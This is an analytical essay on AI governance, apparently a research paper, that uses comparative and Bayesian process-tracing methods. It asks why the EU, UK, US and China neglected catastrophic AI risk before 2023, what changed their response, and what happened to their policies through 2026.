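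Adding a government to the comparison helps most if it has a combination of conditions that none of the four had. Each new combination with a known outcome halves the number of rules that fit, from 16 to 8 and then to 4. Adding one with the same conditions and outcome as a government already in the table eliminates no rules.

Japan would probably add little as a fifth case. Sam Altman began his world tour there, and Japan had no developer of the most capable models, so its conditions match those of the EU or the UK. It also chaired the group that wrote the G7 code, so its language would not be independent evidence.

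Canada would be more useful for explaining binding duties. Its government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of 2023. Canada therefore had a legal route to binding duties but had not adopted them, which counts against the idea that a legal route is enough.

India was outside the G7, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration and the White House had consulted it. If company heads had briefed India's leaders by June 2023, studying India could help separate the effect of company briefings from that of the G7.

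The states that Britain did not invite to Bletchley may be the most valuable cases to add. Many of them probably had no company briefings, no legal route and no domestic AI developers, and they had less contact with the four governments. Studying them could show whether ChatGPT alone was enough to make a government talk about catastrophe. But a small state may have been silent because it had too few officials to write any AI policy, so it would be a poor comparison for the US or China.

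Schwab and colleagues made a broader comparison, mapping the rules on general-purpose AI as of July 2026 in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. They recorded the absence of a rule as carefully as its presence. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. A researcher would therefore find little variation in whether governments address these subjects, but a lot in the legal force of their provisions. The 20 are not independent cases either, since they include some jurisdictions chosen partly because their neighbours copy their rules.

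### What elimination can do

Mahoney and Terrie think that critics judge small-N research by the standards of statistical research, which usually estimates the average effect of a condition across many cases. A study of four governments cannot estimate that. Researchers who study a few cases in depth ask why something happened in those cases. They often look for necessary conditions, without which the outcome does not occur, or sufficient ones, which always produce it. One or two cases can disprove a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient, but they cannot confirm it. For example, India and Costa Rica became democracies while they were poor, so wealth cannot explain why those two did, even though richer countries are more often democratic.

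The table of four governments rules out several claims in this way. One counterexample refutes a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient, even if the governments influenced one another. But researchers usually want to know what a government would do without the influence of others, and a counterexample helps answer that only if other governments did not produce it.

| Eliminated claim | Counterexample | Could other governments' influence explain the counterexample? |
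|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk framing requires a legal route | UK | Unlikely, because Britain's 2021 strategy already used such language |
| Catastrophic-risk framing requires home developers | UK and EU | Unlikely for the UK, but plausible for the EU, whose text was the G7 code |
| A legal route is enough for catastrophic-risk framing | China | Unlikely, because China finished its rules before its invitation to Bletchley |
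| Home developers are enough for catastrophic-risk framing | China | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Binding duties require company briefings | China | Unlikely, because China published its draft before the May meetings |
| Binding duties require home developers | EU | Unlikely, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 |
| Company briefings are enough for binding duties | UK | Plausible, because Britain may have left binding law to the EU |

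Six of the seven eliminations probably hold, mainly because the relevant policies are older than most of the contact in 2023. They also depend on how the cases are coded. If Google DeepMind counts as a British developer, the EU is the only counterexample to the claim that catastrophic-risk framing requires domestic developers, and the EU wrote its text jointly with the US.

The surviving eliminations also support only modest conclusions. Mill pointed out that a condition may contribute to an outcome in some cases even if the outcome occurs without it in others. Domestic developers could have made the American government more alarmed even though Britain became alarmed without them. Lijphart warned that a contrary case seems especially important when there are few cases, and that a single one should not lead researchers to reject a claim about what is likely. Mahoney and Terrie discuss a different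 kind of claim, so they and Lijphart can both be right.

Claims that the table does not rule out are suggestions to test with other evidence, such as process tracing. The most interesting is that governments use catastrophic-risk framing only after company briefings. Three governments fit this claim, which seems encouraging because Mahoney and Terrie cite a calculation in which five consistent cases can give 95% confidence that a condition is necessary.

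In a simple version of such a calculation, the odds are even that the condition is necessary, and if it is not, half of the governments with the outcome would still have the condition. After n consistent cases, the probability that the condition is necessary is 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ), which is 97% for five cases and 89% for three. But the EU, the UK and the US wrote the G7 code together, and if their shared language counts as one decision, they are one case and the probability is only 67%. The three governments probably count as somewhere between one and three independent cases, so the probability lies between 67% and 89% if the starting assumptions are reasonable.

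Comparing a country with itself at different dates, as Lijphart advises, weakens the claim more. The British government used catastrophic-risk framing in its 2021 strategy, when it had no home developers by this definition, no AI bill and, as far as is known, no company briefings like those of May 2023. Adding Britain in 2021 as a fifth case eliminates the rule that only company briefings lead to catastrophic-risk framing. No other single-cause rule fits the five cases, and neither does any rule in which each condition can only make that framing more likely.

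A researcher could defend the claim by counting only prominent uses of the framing, since the 2021 strategy mentioned the danger only briefly. The claim would then be about what made the danger central to British policy, not what first made officials aware of it.

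## Reasoning from the 2023 response back to the earlier neglect

The fourth premise of the argument about 2023 is that governments had neglected catastrophic AI risk because whatever made them act that year had been absent. This reversal assumption could be false even if researchers knew exactly why each government acted. For example, a fire alarm can wake a man who fell asleep because he was tired, but the absence of an alarm doesn't explain why he fell asleep.

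Medicine has a well-known version of the mistake. Advertisements for some antidepressants told Americans that depression may come from a lack of serotonin, a chemical in the brain. Lacking direct proof, supporters of this idea often pointed out that drugs that raise serotonin relieve depression. Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, reply that aspirin cures headaches, but this doesn't prove headaches come from too little aspirin in the brain. They also cite trials in which two drugs that hardly affect serotonin worked just as well. When several treatments relieve a condition, the success of one is weak evidence of what caused it.

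The missing alarm does explain why the man didn't wake sooner, because if it had rung an hour earlier, he would have woken an hour earlier. Someone who wants governments to notice the next danger sooner may care more about what would have drawn their attention earlier than about why they neglected the danger in the first place. But the reversal assumption can also be wrong about what would have drawn their attention.

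### When the inference works

Let X be something that may have made a government act in 2023, such as a briefing from the heads of AI companies. The lack of X explains the earlier inaction if X would have made the government act under the conditions of, say, 2019. To infer this from what happened in 2023, a researcher needs to know that X was absent before and that nothing else relevant changed in the meantime. The second condition is harder to establish. If it holds, X must have been enough to end the neglect, because only X could have made the difference.

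| | Conditions before 2023 | Conditions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | Neglect | Unknown |
| With X | Unknown | Action |

The claim that X caused the response means that the government would not have acted in 2023 without X. If the lack of X also explains the earlier neglect, the government would have acted sooner with it. These claims are about different cells of the table, and nobody has observed either cell. Each could contain neglect or action, so there are four possible combinations.

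| In 2023 without X | Before 2023 with X | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Action | X made the difference at both times, so the reversal assumption holds |
| Neglect | Neglect | X worked only in combination with something else that was new |
| Action | Action | Something else would have been enough in 2023, but X would have ended the neglect sooner |
| Action | Neglect | X made no difference at either time |

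X caused the response in the first two rows. A researcher could therefore prove that company briefings changed British policy in May 2023 and still not know whether the same briefings would have changed anything in 2019. By May 2023, ChatGPT had spread around the world, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and prominent scientists had called for a pause. The briefings may have needed all of that to be persuasive.

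The American report of 2016 and the British strategy of 2021 both raised the danger, and little followed in either country. This is some evidence that the earlier neglect was not simply due to a lack of information. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that governments lacked briefings like those of 2023, because neither government had yet heard the warning from executives whose product was already in the news.

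China's domestic rules of 2023 did not cover loss of control over AI. Whatever prompted them did not end the neglect of that risk, so the rules cannot help explain it. The remaining cases are the EU, the UK and the US, which wrote the G7 code together.

Social scientists often assume that causes work the same way in both directions. Haffert and Ergen's *The Symmetric Fallacy* cites a survey of 30 articles from leading political science journals, all but one of which made this assumption. Many researchers, for example, think the decline of trade unions increased inequality, and commentators often conclude that stronger unions would reduce it again. Haffert and Ergen argue that this doesn't follow, because a change can create habits and interests that outlast its cause, people react differently to gains and losses, and institutional rules can make it easier to move in one direction than in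 the other.

A government with no AI specialists has nobody to tell it that it needs them, so it may keep ignoring AI long after its original reason for doing so has disappeared. Attention can also persist. Britain secured funding for its AI Safety Institute until 2030, and the staff will presumably keep looking for dangers even if ministers lose interest.

*Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation* distinguishes causes that act once, like a rock shattering a bottle, from causes that must keep acting, like a weight holding a spring stretched. ChatGPT's release was more like the rock. The neglect had lasted for years, so it was probably due at least in part to something that was present throughout. Economic rivalry and a lack of specialists could both have played this role. Removing either might have ended the neglect, but so might a shock strong enough to overcome them,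 and in that case the obstacle could remain after the government has acted.

### What each kind of influence implies about earlier inaction

If one government influenced another in 2023, the kind of influence suggests what the second government had lacked before.

If governments acted in 2023 because they had learned from others, this suggests that they had previously lacked information, either about the danger or about what to do. The American and British documents of 2016 and 2021 show that some officials knew of the danger. They had much less information about what to do, because no government had yet tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or made developers report on them. Better communication between governments could not have supplied knowledge that none of them had. Learning from others therefore explains why the followers were late, but it doesn't explain why no government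 had gone first.

Governments may have held back because of competition, if regulating first would have put them at a disadvantage in the kind of race to the bottom that Tallberg and colleagues warn about. This explanation requires officials to have known about the danger, since they could not have held back from rules they had never considered. It also explains the lack of binding rules on developers, which could have driven companies away, better than the lack of research. Hiring a dozen specialists to study the risk would hardly have driven companies away, yet governments did very little of that before 2023.

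Emulation suggests that the subject lacked legitimacy. Maggetti and Gilardi point out that supporters have to justify a policy while it is unusual, but social acceptance moves the burden of proof to opponents, who then have to explain why their country should be without it. Some policies are taboo even though they might be beneficial. An official who raised the end of humanity at a budget meeting in 2018 would probably have faced this problem, and Boris Johnson's joke about "pink-eyed terminators" suggests how easily the subject invited ridicule. Still, it was not completely taboo, since the American committee discussed it openly and gave reasons for setting it aside.

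Governments already had several forums in which to agree on a response, although the cooperation in 2023 suggests they had none. The OECD agreed on principles for AI in 2019, and UNESCO adopted recommendations on AI ethics in 2021. The G7 also took up a plan in 2019 for an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023). Governments could have discussed catastrophic risk in any of these places, but they had no meeting with that subject on its agenda, which leaves the question of why nobody had put it there.

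One visible response can fit all of these explanations. Six days after Sunak announced Britain's AI safety institute, the US announced its own.

| Kind of influence | Why the US might have followed | What it would have lacked before |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Britain had shown that a government could recruit people to test AI models | Information about a workable policy |
| Competition | Britain had already gone first, and the US did not want London to become the centre for testing | Protection from the cost of moving first |
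| Emulation | A respected ally had made such a body look normal | Legitimacy |
| Cooperation | Two institutes could share the work of testing the same companies | A partner and a forum |

The US may also have acted for its own reasons, in which case the announcement supports none of these rows. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, describes the "twin challenge" of establishing that diffusion took place and telling its mechanisms apart. Anyone who reasons back to the neglect has to do both and also defend the reversal assumption.

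Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed diffusion studies and found 22 instances in which researchers had used joint membership of an organisation as an indicator of a mechanism. The mechanism was emulation in 14 instances, learning in seven and competition in one. If G7 members responded to advanced AI in similar ways, a researcher could read the same data as emulation, which would imply that governments had previously lacked legitimacy, or as learning, which would imply that they had lacked information.

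### Whether governments borrowed the neglect

Galton's problem also applies to the years before 2023. Four linked governments that neglected catastrophic risk provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence for a common cause, such as the lack of a visible warning. The discount for linked cases applies in full because the argument relies on what the governments had in common.

Suppose the common cause would have made any government neglect the danger, and that without it each government would have had a 1/2 chance of neglecting it. If the four governments decided independently, the probability that all of them would neglect the danger is 1 with the common cause and 1/16 without it, so their shared neglect favours the common cause by 16 to 1. If all four took their view of AI from a single source, the probabilities are 1 and 1/2, and their shared neglect favours the common cause by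 only 2 to 1.

Governments shared texts. The G20, a group of major economies that includes China, the US, the UK and the EU, based its AI principles on the OECD's, and Choung and colleagues report that its members committed in 2020 to advancing them. They list the values behind the principles as inclusiveness, human-centricity, transparency, robustness and accountability. These values belong to the ethics half of the competitiveness-and-ethics frame, the view of AI that dominated policy before 2023. National documents also use some of this vocabulary. In its strategy, Norway calls for "transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability", which matches the last three values in the same order.

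National strategies spread quickly in the same period. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022. To study their contents, they searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and kept the 74 documents they could obtain in English, including updates. They read the documents once to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, and again to record whether each item was present, saving the passage that supported each decision. Of the 74 documents, 51 date from 2017 to 2022, including 18 from 2019.

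Faveri and Bhasin found that the strategies became more alike, especially after 2020. Building national capacity, for example, is a goal in 61 of the 74 strategies. They think this fits a process in which the first countries to publish, Canada, China and Finland, set the language that others adopted.

Faveri and Bhasin's data support that account only weakly. They plotted how many strategies contained each item in each year, so, as they acknowledge, an item can seem to spread simply because governments published more strategies. They define convergence as movement from different starting points towards a common position. But the main economic goals were present in every year from 2017, so the strategies seem to have been similar on these subjects from the start. Later governments may have copied the first ones, or each may have seen a new technology as an obvious economic opportunity. Faveri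 and Bhasin say that the causes of convergence remain underexplored.

The EU gives a clearer case of outside influence. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) covers 22 documents from 21 countries in the EU and its wider economic area, published between September 2017 and February 2020. In December 2018, a European Commission plan required every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. Many missed the deadline, and nine countries in the area still had no strategy when Bucher and colleagues collected their documents. They write that member states developed their strategies independently of the Commission's texts. But governments that wrote a strategy because the Commission required one did not independently decide that they needed it.

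The strategies also refer to one another's countries. Finland's frequently mentions the lead of the US and China, Iceland's says the country is on a par with its Nordic neighbours, and Belgium's warns that "we are at risk of falling behind". These governments were plainly watching each other, but they were watching for economic advantage.

The dates are a serious objection to the idea that the OECD or the G20 caused the neglect. The American committee set long-term worries aside in 2016, and China published its plan for AI in 2017. In 2018 the European Commission set out an approach that combined industrial strength, preparation for social change and an ethical and legal framework. The same year, a House of Lords committee in Britain decided that the real risks were mundane. All four had settled on much the same view of AI before the OECD agreed on its principles, so the principles more likely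 recorded what the governments behind them already thought. The four were not necessarily independent, since the American report was public when the others wrote theirs, but any borrowing would have happened when there were far fewer shared texts.

The shared texts could still have helped prolong the neglect. After 2019, an official who wanted to write about loss of control had to depart from a list that many governments had approved. The list may have made the subject easier to leave out, but it did not prevent governments from raising it, since Britain's 2021 strategy did so in one short passage.

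Borrowed omissions are also harder to prove than borrowed phrases. Any document leaves out almost every possible subject, so two strategies that both omit the risk of machines escaping control need not be connected. But an omission can still spread when a government copies a text with that gap. In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that other governments would adopt parts of the EU's planned AI rules, and noted that the Commission's proposal did not class foundation models as high-risk. Any government that had copied the proposal that summer would have copied this gap too, without deciding that such models were safe.

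### Local reasons for a shared frame

Several studies emphasise how much national AI strategies differ. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* examines how the goals of 15 to 20 strategies from an OECD database fit their methods and policy tools, and finds distinct patterns for different models of governance. *Leveraging national AI strategies for business growth*, a research summary from Australia's Queensland University of Technology, describes how the approaches of 34 countries vary on six attributes, from data management to industry focus. *How countries write their AI futures*, published in LSE Business Review, reports a text analysis which found that national priorities combine in more ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest.

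Governments differ more than they would if they had simply copied a template. But they differ in how they pursued growth and ethical AI. These differences cannot explain why nearly all governments left out catastrophe, because a cause that varies by country is a poor explanation for an omission that almost every country shares.

Interviews give more direct evidence of domestic motives. One policy adviser told Bucher and colleagues that one country's president had imposed the strategy's rhetoric about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. Another country wanted to be a regional hub for innovation. A different adviser complained about media "hysteria" over AI, and Bucher and colleagues conclude that the strategies were partly an attempt to calm it.

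This last motive could help explain the neglect, because a government that wants to reassure people has a reason to leave out the most frightening possibilities. But the adviser did not say what the hysteria was about, and it may have been about jobs. Bucher and colleagues had only three interviews, from unnamed countries, and used them mainly as context for the documents. One of the researchers also sat on three committees that were drafting strategies, which gave the team a closer view than the documents alone would have.

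The president's fear and the regional ambition were domestic reasons to act, but both came from comparing the country with others. In cases like these, it may be a mistake to classify a policy as either domestic or foreign in origin. Leaders chose the frame for their own purposes, which included keeping up with their neighbours.

Governments also need local reasons to accept a borrowed frame. In Braun and Gilardi's model, a government that sees no gain in a policy will not adopt it, however easy it is to copy. Governments seem to have been selective. The G7's planned panel of 2019 was meant to ground AI development in human rights, inclusion, diversity and innovation. Yet in Faveri and Bhasin's sample, only 23 of the 74 strategies have human rights as a goal, while nearly all include ethical use as a principle. Their coding treats goals and principles as separate categories, so the gap may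 overstate the difference. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to be similarly selective. They thought it was more likely than the US to borrow from EU law, as it often had before, but unlikely to copy protections for individuals against the state's own use of AI.

Those who think the neglect had domestic causes can therefore accept that governments borrowed the frame and still ask why it suited each of them. The most likely reason is that economic growth is popular nearly everywhere and almost nobody objects to ethics in principle. If so, the four governments were like people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, to use Maggetti and Gilardi's comparison. They would then be separate cases after all, with a common cause that has nothing to do with missing warnings.

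However, a government can have reasons to accept the frame without having any reason to reject what it leaves out. A finance minister may put competitiveness first because growth wins elections, without having thought about catastrophic risk. That motive explains what the strategy contains, but it doesn't show that the government weighed the danger and decided against acting, which explanations such as rivalry usually assume.

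The four governments' neglect was probably partly independent and partly shared. Each government had its own reasons to treat AI as an economic opportunity, and the main ones were similar enough that governments could reach the same view without copying one another. Shared principles and the rush to publish strategies then made that view standard, so its persistence from 2019 to 2022 is weaker evidence about each government than its first appearance. The best evidence about what sustained the view is a reason for inaction that officials gave at the time.

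The American committee of 2016 gave two reasons for the neglect. One was that human-level AI was at least decades away, which ChatGPT made less convincing. This gives the reversal assumption some independent support, because the obstacle is on record and weakened before the government acted. However, Bruce Reed, who led the work on Biden's order, worried most about fakes, and that fear does not depend on how far away human-level AI is.

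Britain's 2021 strategy does not fit this pattern. The government had already accepted that the danger was serious and had promised to work on it. Little followed, and Sunak's talks with three company heads in 2023 cannot show whether this was because ministers in 2021 lacked expertise, time or interest.

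## Evidence that can separate home-grown from borrowed policy

Comparing the EU, China, the UK and the US cannot show which of them would have acted without the others in 2023, but evidence from inside each government might. A dated draft, a copied paragraph or an official's recollection can count for or against the claim that a policy was home-grown. Process tracing is a method for weighing such evidence.

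### What a clue can prove

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts clues into four tests by how passing or failing would affect a claim. The examples here concern the claim that one government borrowed its AI policy from another.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker | The policy came out just before an international summit |
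| Hoop | Survives, but gains little | Nearly ruled out | Officials knew of the foreign policy before they settled their own |
| Smoking gun | Nearly proved | Only a little weaker | An official's email proposes copying a foreign clause |
| Doubly decisive | Nearly proved, with rival claims nearly ruled out | Nearly ruled out | A full drafting history gives the source of every change |

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. The claim that Biden's executive order inspired China's rules on generative AI fails, because China finished the rules in July 2023 and Biden signed the order in October. The claim that the British summit influenced the order passes, since American officials knew about the summit well before they finished drafting. But passing is only weak evidence of influence, because the officials also knew about many things that had no effect on the order.

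Finding a smoking gun matters much more than failing to find one. An email showing that an American official pasted a British clause into the order would come close to proving that Britain influenced that clause. The lack of such an email proves little, because officials can also pick up ideas by phone.

These categories are only rough. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, withdrew his earlier statement that passing a smoking-gun test is enough to confirm an explanation, because no evidence can make one completely certain. He prefers to use the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. In his example, a researcher thinks an explanation has a 40% chance of being right. The evidence would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong, a ratio of 4 to 1.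 Finding the evidence raises the chance to 73%, while failing to find it lowers the chance only to 36%.

### An example from even odds

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a government's AI policy is equally likely to be home-grown or borrowed, then finds a draft that predates any foreign contact on the subject. Such a draft might exist for 80% of home-grown policies. It might also exist for 20% of borrowed ones, because officials sometimes abandon most of what they first wrote. On those figures, the odds are now 4 to 1 that the policy was home-grown.

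Next, the researcher finds that the final text contains a clause copied from abroad. If 20% of home-grown policies and 60% of borrowed ones contain such a clause, it counts 3 to 1 against a home-grown policy. To combine the clues, the researcher multiplies:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the draft × ratio for the clause = 1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. The two clues nearly cancel.

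This multiplication is correct only if, under either account, the early draft does not change the probability of a copied clause. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, therefore advise researchers to assess each clue given those they have already counted. Here that could move the answer in either direction. If a government had its own draft and still ended up with a borrowed policy, the foreign material may have come in through later edits, which would make a copied clause more likely. Alternatively, foreign officials may have persuaded ministers to change their priorities, and the drafters may have needed no foreign wording, which would make a copied clause less likely.

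| How borrowing would have happened, given the early draft | Copied clause if home-grown | Copied clause if borrowed | What the clause is worth | Probability of home-grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection with the draft | 20% | 60% | 3 to 1 against | 57% |
| Through later edits | 20% | 90% | 4.5 to 1 against | 47% |
| Through persuasion | 20% | 30% | 1.5 to 1 against | 73% |

The same two documents can thus make it slightly unlikely or fairly likely that a policy is home-grown. Galton's problem applies to evidence as well as to governments. Bennett notes that a clue adds nothing if it follows entirely from another, so ten news reports of an early draft count as one clue if they all rely on the same leak.

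None of these ratios is large. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, adding 10 decibels for each tenfold increase in the ratio. A ratio of 4 to 1 is about 6 decibels, which they consider too weak to call a smoking gun. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, as decisive. Reaching that level would take five independent clues of 4 to 1, all in the same direction.

The percentages are also guesses, and Fairfield and Charman warn that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Writing them down still helps two researchers see where they disagree. A researcher who initially gave the policy only a 20% chance of being home-grown would end at 25% after considering the same two clues, so both researchers would at least move in the same direction.

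The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman imagine that the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a copied clause is strong evidence that a policy was not home-grown if the clause could only have come from another government, but much weaker evidence if an AI company had given both governments the same wording.

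### Dates of first drafts

The order of events can show that a suspected influence came too late to have started a policy. One explanation for the spread of private pensions in Latin America was pressure from the World Bank. Starke reports that the political scientist Kurt Weyland reconstructed the decisions in five countries and found that the Bank and the International Monetary Fund had mostly supported reforms already under way.

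For 2023, dates are most useful as evidence about the EU and China. The European Commission's proposal for an AI law and China's draft rules both predate the G7 talks and the announcement of Sunak's summit, so neither can have been a response to them. The British government called action on foundation models premature at the end of March and announced the summit on 7 June, so whatever changed its policy probably did so in the intervening period of about ten weeks. The American record includes a date for the announcement of Biden's order, but not for its individual clauses.

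Some of the missing drafts should eventually become public. Researchers can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, though some advice may stay closed longer. British departments normally transfer files to the National Archives after 20 years, and people can ask for them sooner. In Brussels, the most useful papers would be the tables in which negotiators set out each institution's position side by side, especially those from October to December 2023. China's government is unlikely to release the drafts it wrote between April and July, so researchers have a better chance of interviewing scholars who commented on them.

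A document's early date can mislead if the part in question was added later. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for powerful general-purpose models, so its date is no evidence that the EU's later rules on them were home-grown. Officials also discuss plans before they publish them. An American draft from August 2023 would predate Britain's published objectives for the summit but could still reflect Biden's talks with Sunak in June.

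### Reused text

The best textual evidence of borrowing is a copied mistake, because two governments are very unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Starke cites a study that found such errors in legislation. Nothing as clear has been found in the AI policies of 2023, although the G7 code repeats distinctive phrases from the American company commitments and several governments chose the name "AI Safety Institute".

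To trace those phrases further back, a researcher would need the successive drafts of the G7 code, the two-page note that Margrethe Vestager gave Gina Raimondo in Luleå, and the companies' papers from the spring of 2023. If a phrase appeared first in the companies' papers, each government may have taken it from them rather than from another government, and its policy could still be home-grown. In the worked example, suppose this possibility doubled the share of home-grown policies with a copied clause, from 20% to 40%. The clause would then count only 1.5 to 1 against a home-grown policy, and the probability that the policy was home-grown would rise from 57% to 73%.

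A search for shared wording misses ideas that governments borrow without copying the text. Starke points out that governments adapt and rename policies as they adopt them, and that policymakers sometimes hide foreign influence to keep the credit for a reform. The search can also exaggerate foreign influence. An official may copy a foreign definition because it is well written, even though parliament would have passed the law anyway.

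### Officials' testimony

Interviews can reveal influence that doesn't show in a policy's text. In Weyland's study, as Starke retells it, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry went to a business conference where the architect of Chile's pension reform was speaking. She talked with him over lunch, and later described the meeting as a turning point and the start of Bolivia's privatisation project. Evidence from the other countries was seldom as clear.

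Vestager handed Raimondo her note over lunch, but neither has publicly explained what came of it. The American and European accounts of the G7 code came from governments that wanted credit for influencing others. Almost nobody has said on the record that their own government borrowed a policy from abroad.

Such an admission would be stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose officials deny foreign influence 90% of the time when there was none and 60% of the time when there was some. A denial then favours a home-grown policy by only 1.5 to 1. Officials would admit influence 40% of the time when there was some and 10% of the time when there was none, so an admission favours borrowing by 4 to 1. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony this way. The evidence from an interview is that someone made a statement, and the researcher has to ask how likely that person was to make it under each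 explanation.

Researchers should interview the people who drafted or negotiated the texts: Bruce Reed's staff in Washington, Matthew Clifford and Jonathan Black in London, and the EU's negotiators in Brussels. They should interview them separately and soon, because people's memories change to fit published accounts, and two officials who tell the same story may both have read it in the same newspaper.

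Even honest witnesses may not know why a foreign example appealed to their government. Starke quotes critics of process tracing on Australia's adoption of British public-sector reforms. Australian officials may have looked to Britain because of colonial history, economic ties or competition, and knowing more about the British reforms would not show which. Similarly, archival records might prove that the US copied Britain's safety institute without showing whether it did so because it lacked information, legitimacy or a partner.

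### Governments outside the clubs

If governments with little connection to the G7 or the Bletchley summit adopted similar policies at the same time, a common shock is a better explanation than mutual influence. China, the usual example, only partly fits. It reacted quickly to ChatGPT without allies, but its rules hardly dealt with catastrophic risk, and its later counterpart to the safety institutes grew out of contact with foreign scientists.

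The most useful evidence would come from the many governments that Britain did not invite to the Bletchley summit. Their parliamentary debates are often public, and a search of the 2023 records could show whether anyone raised loss of control or AI-assisted weapons before the Bletchley Declaration appeared. Interviews could then establish whether civil servants had been following events in London and Washington. Nobody seems to have done this systematically.

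Silence from the governments of small countries that had no AI specialists in 2023 would be hard to interpret. It could easily be mistaken for a lack of interest, when those governments may have lacked the means to act. Starke summarises a study of aircraft carriers, which only Britain, the US and Japan have fully learned to use in war. The Soviet Union built some carriers, but it lacked the money for the supporting fleet and the organisation to run large carrier operations. An observer who counted only full adopters might have concluded that Soviet leaders were not interested.

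### What lasted after 2024

A government that adopted a policy mainly to match or please others has less reason to keep it once the others lose interest. If a policy lasts without outside support, that is some evidence that it had domestic roots. The years after 2023 look like a good test, because the US changed course after taking part in nearly every joint effort of 2023.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. That February, the US and the UK declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China, France, India and dozens of other countries signed. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

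The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit declaration and renamed their AI institutes, but it is unclear whether they were abandoning a policy fashion. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the declaration did not deal sufficiently with national security, so the two governments withheld their signatures for nearly opposite reasons. They were also still in close contact, so their actions are not independent signs of retreat.

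Both institutes also kept testing models. Britain's continued to work on the risks of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, with money that an earlier government had committed. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the entry *2025 AI Action Plan* lists model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the priorities of Trump's July 2025 plan. CAISI is still the US government's largest source of expertise in testing advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and five leading developers let it evaluate their systems. But its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

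The EU's record shows that persistence can mislead researchers about where a policy came from. In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which makes them the most clearly home-grown AI policy discussed here. The amendment did not postpone the duties for powerful general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and are more likely to owe something to the contacts of 2023. A researcher who relied on persistence alone would take the high-risk duties to be borrowed and the general-purpose duties to be home-grown.

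In China, official concern about AI grew while the government had no official channel with the US on the subject. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the Asia Society reports that these talks ended with the change of US president. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival.

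The framework is better evidence of domestic concern than the essay, even though its language is milder. Before the essay appeared, Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and China had announced a new AI dialogue with the US, so Chinese writers again had a foreign audience for such warnings. The framework appeared when no official dialogue was open, although Chinese scientists had stayed in touch with foreign colleagues. Neither document can show that China's 2023 response was home-grown, because the 2023 rules did not cover these dangers.

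### New leaders, new models and new incidents

The strongest objection to using persistence as evidence is that too much else changed. The US changed presidents, Britain changed its governing party, AI became far more capable, and AI systems caused incidents. Any of these changes could end a home-grown policy or revive a borrowed one.

The American measures of 2026 illustrate this. Trump began the year opposed to most regulation of AI developers. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order his administration's first direct engagement with such testing. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access, and the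 National Security Agency runs classified tests of the models' cyberattack abilities.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government now effectively decides when companies may release powerful models. It also describes the duties Biden's order placed on companies as small by comparison. The think tank has political reasons to stress the contrast, but its account makes clear that a new capability came first and the policy followed within two months.

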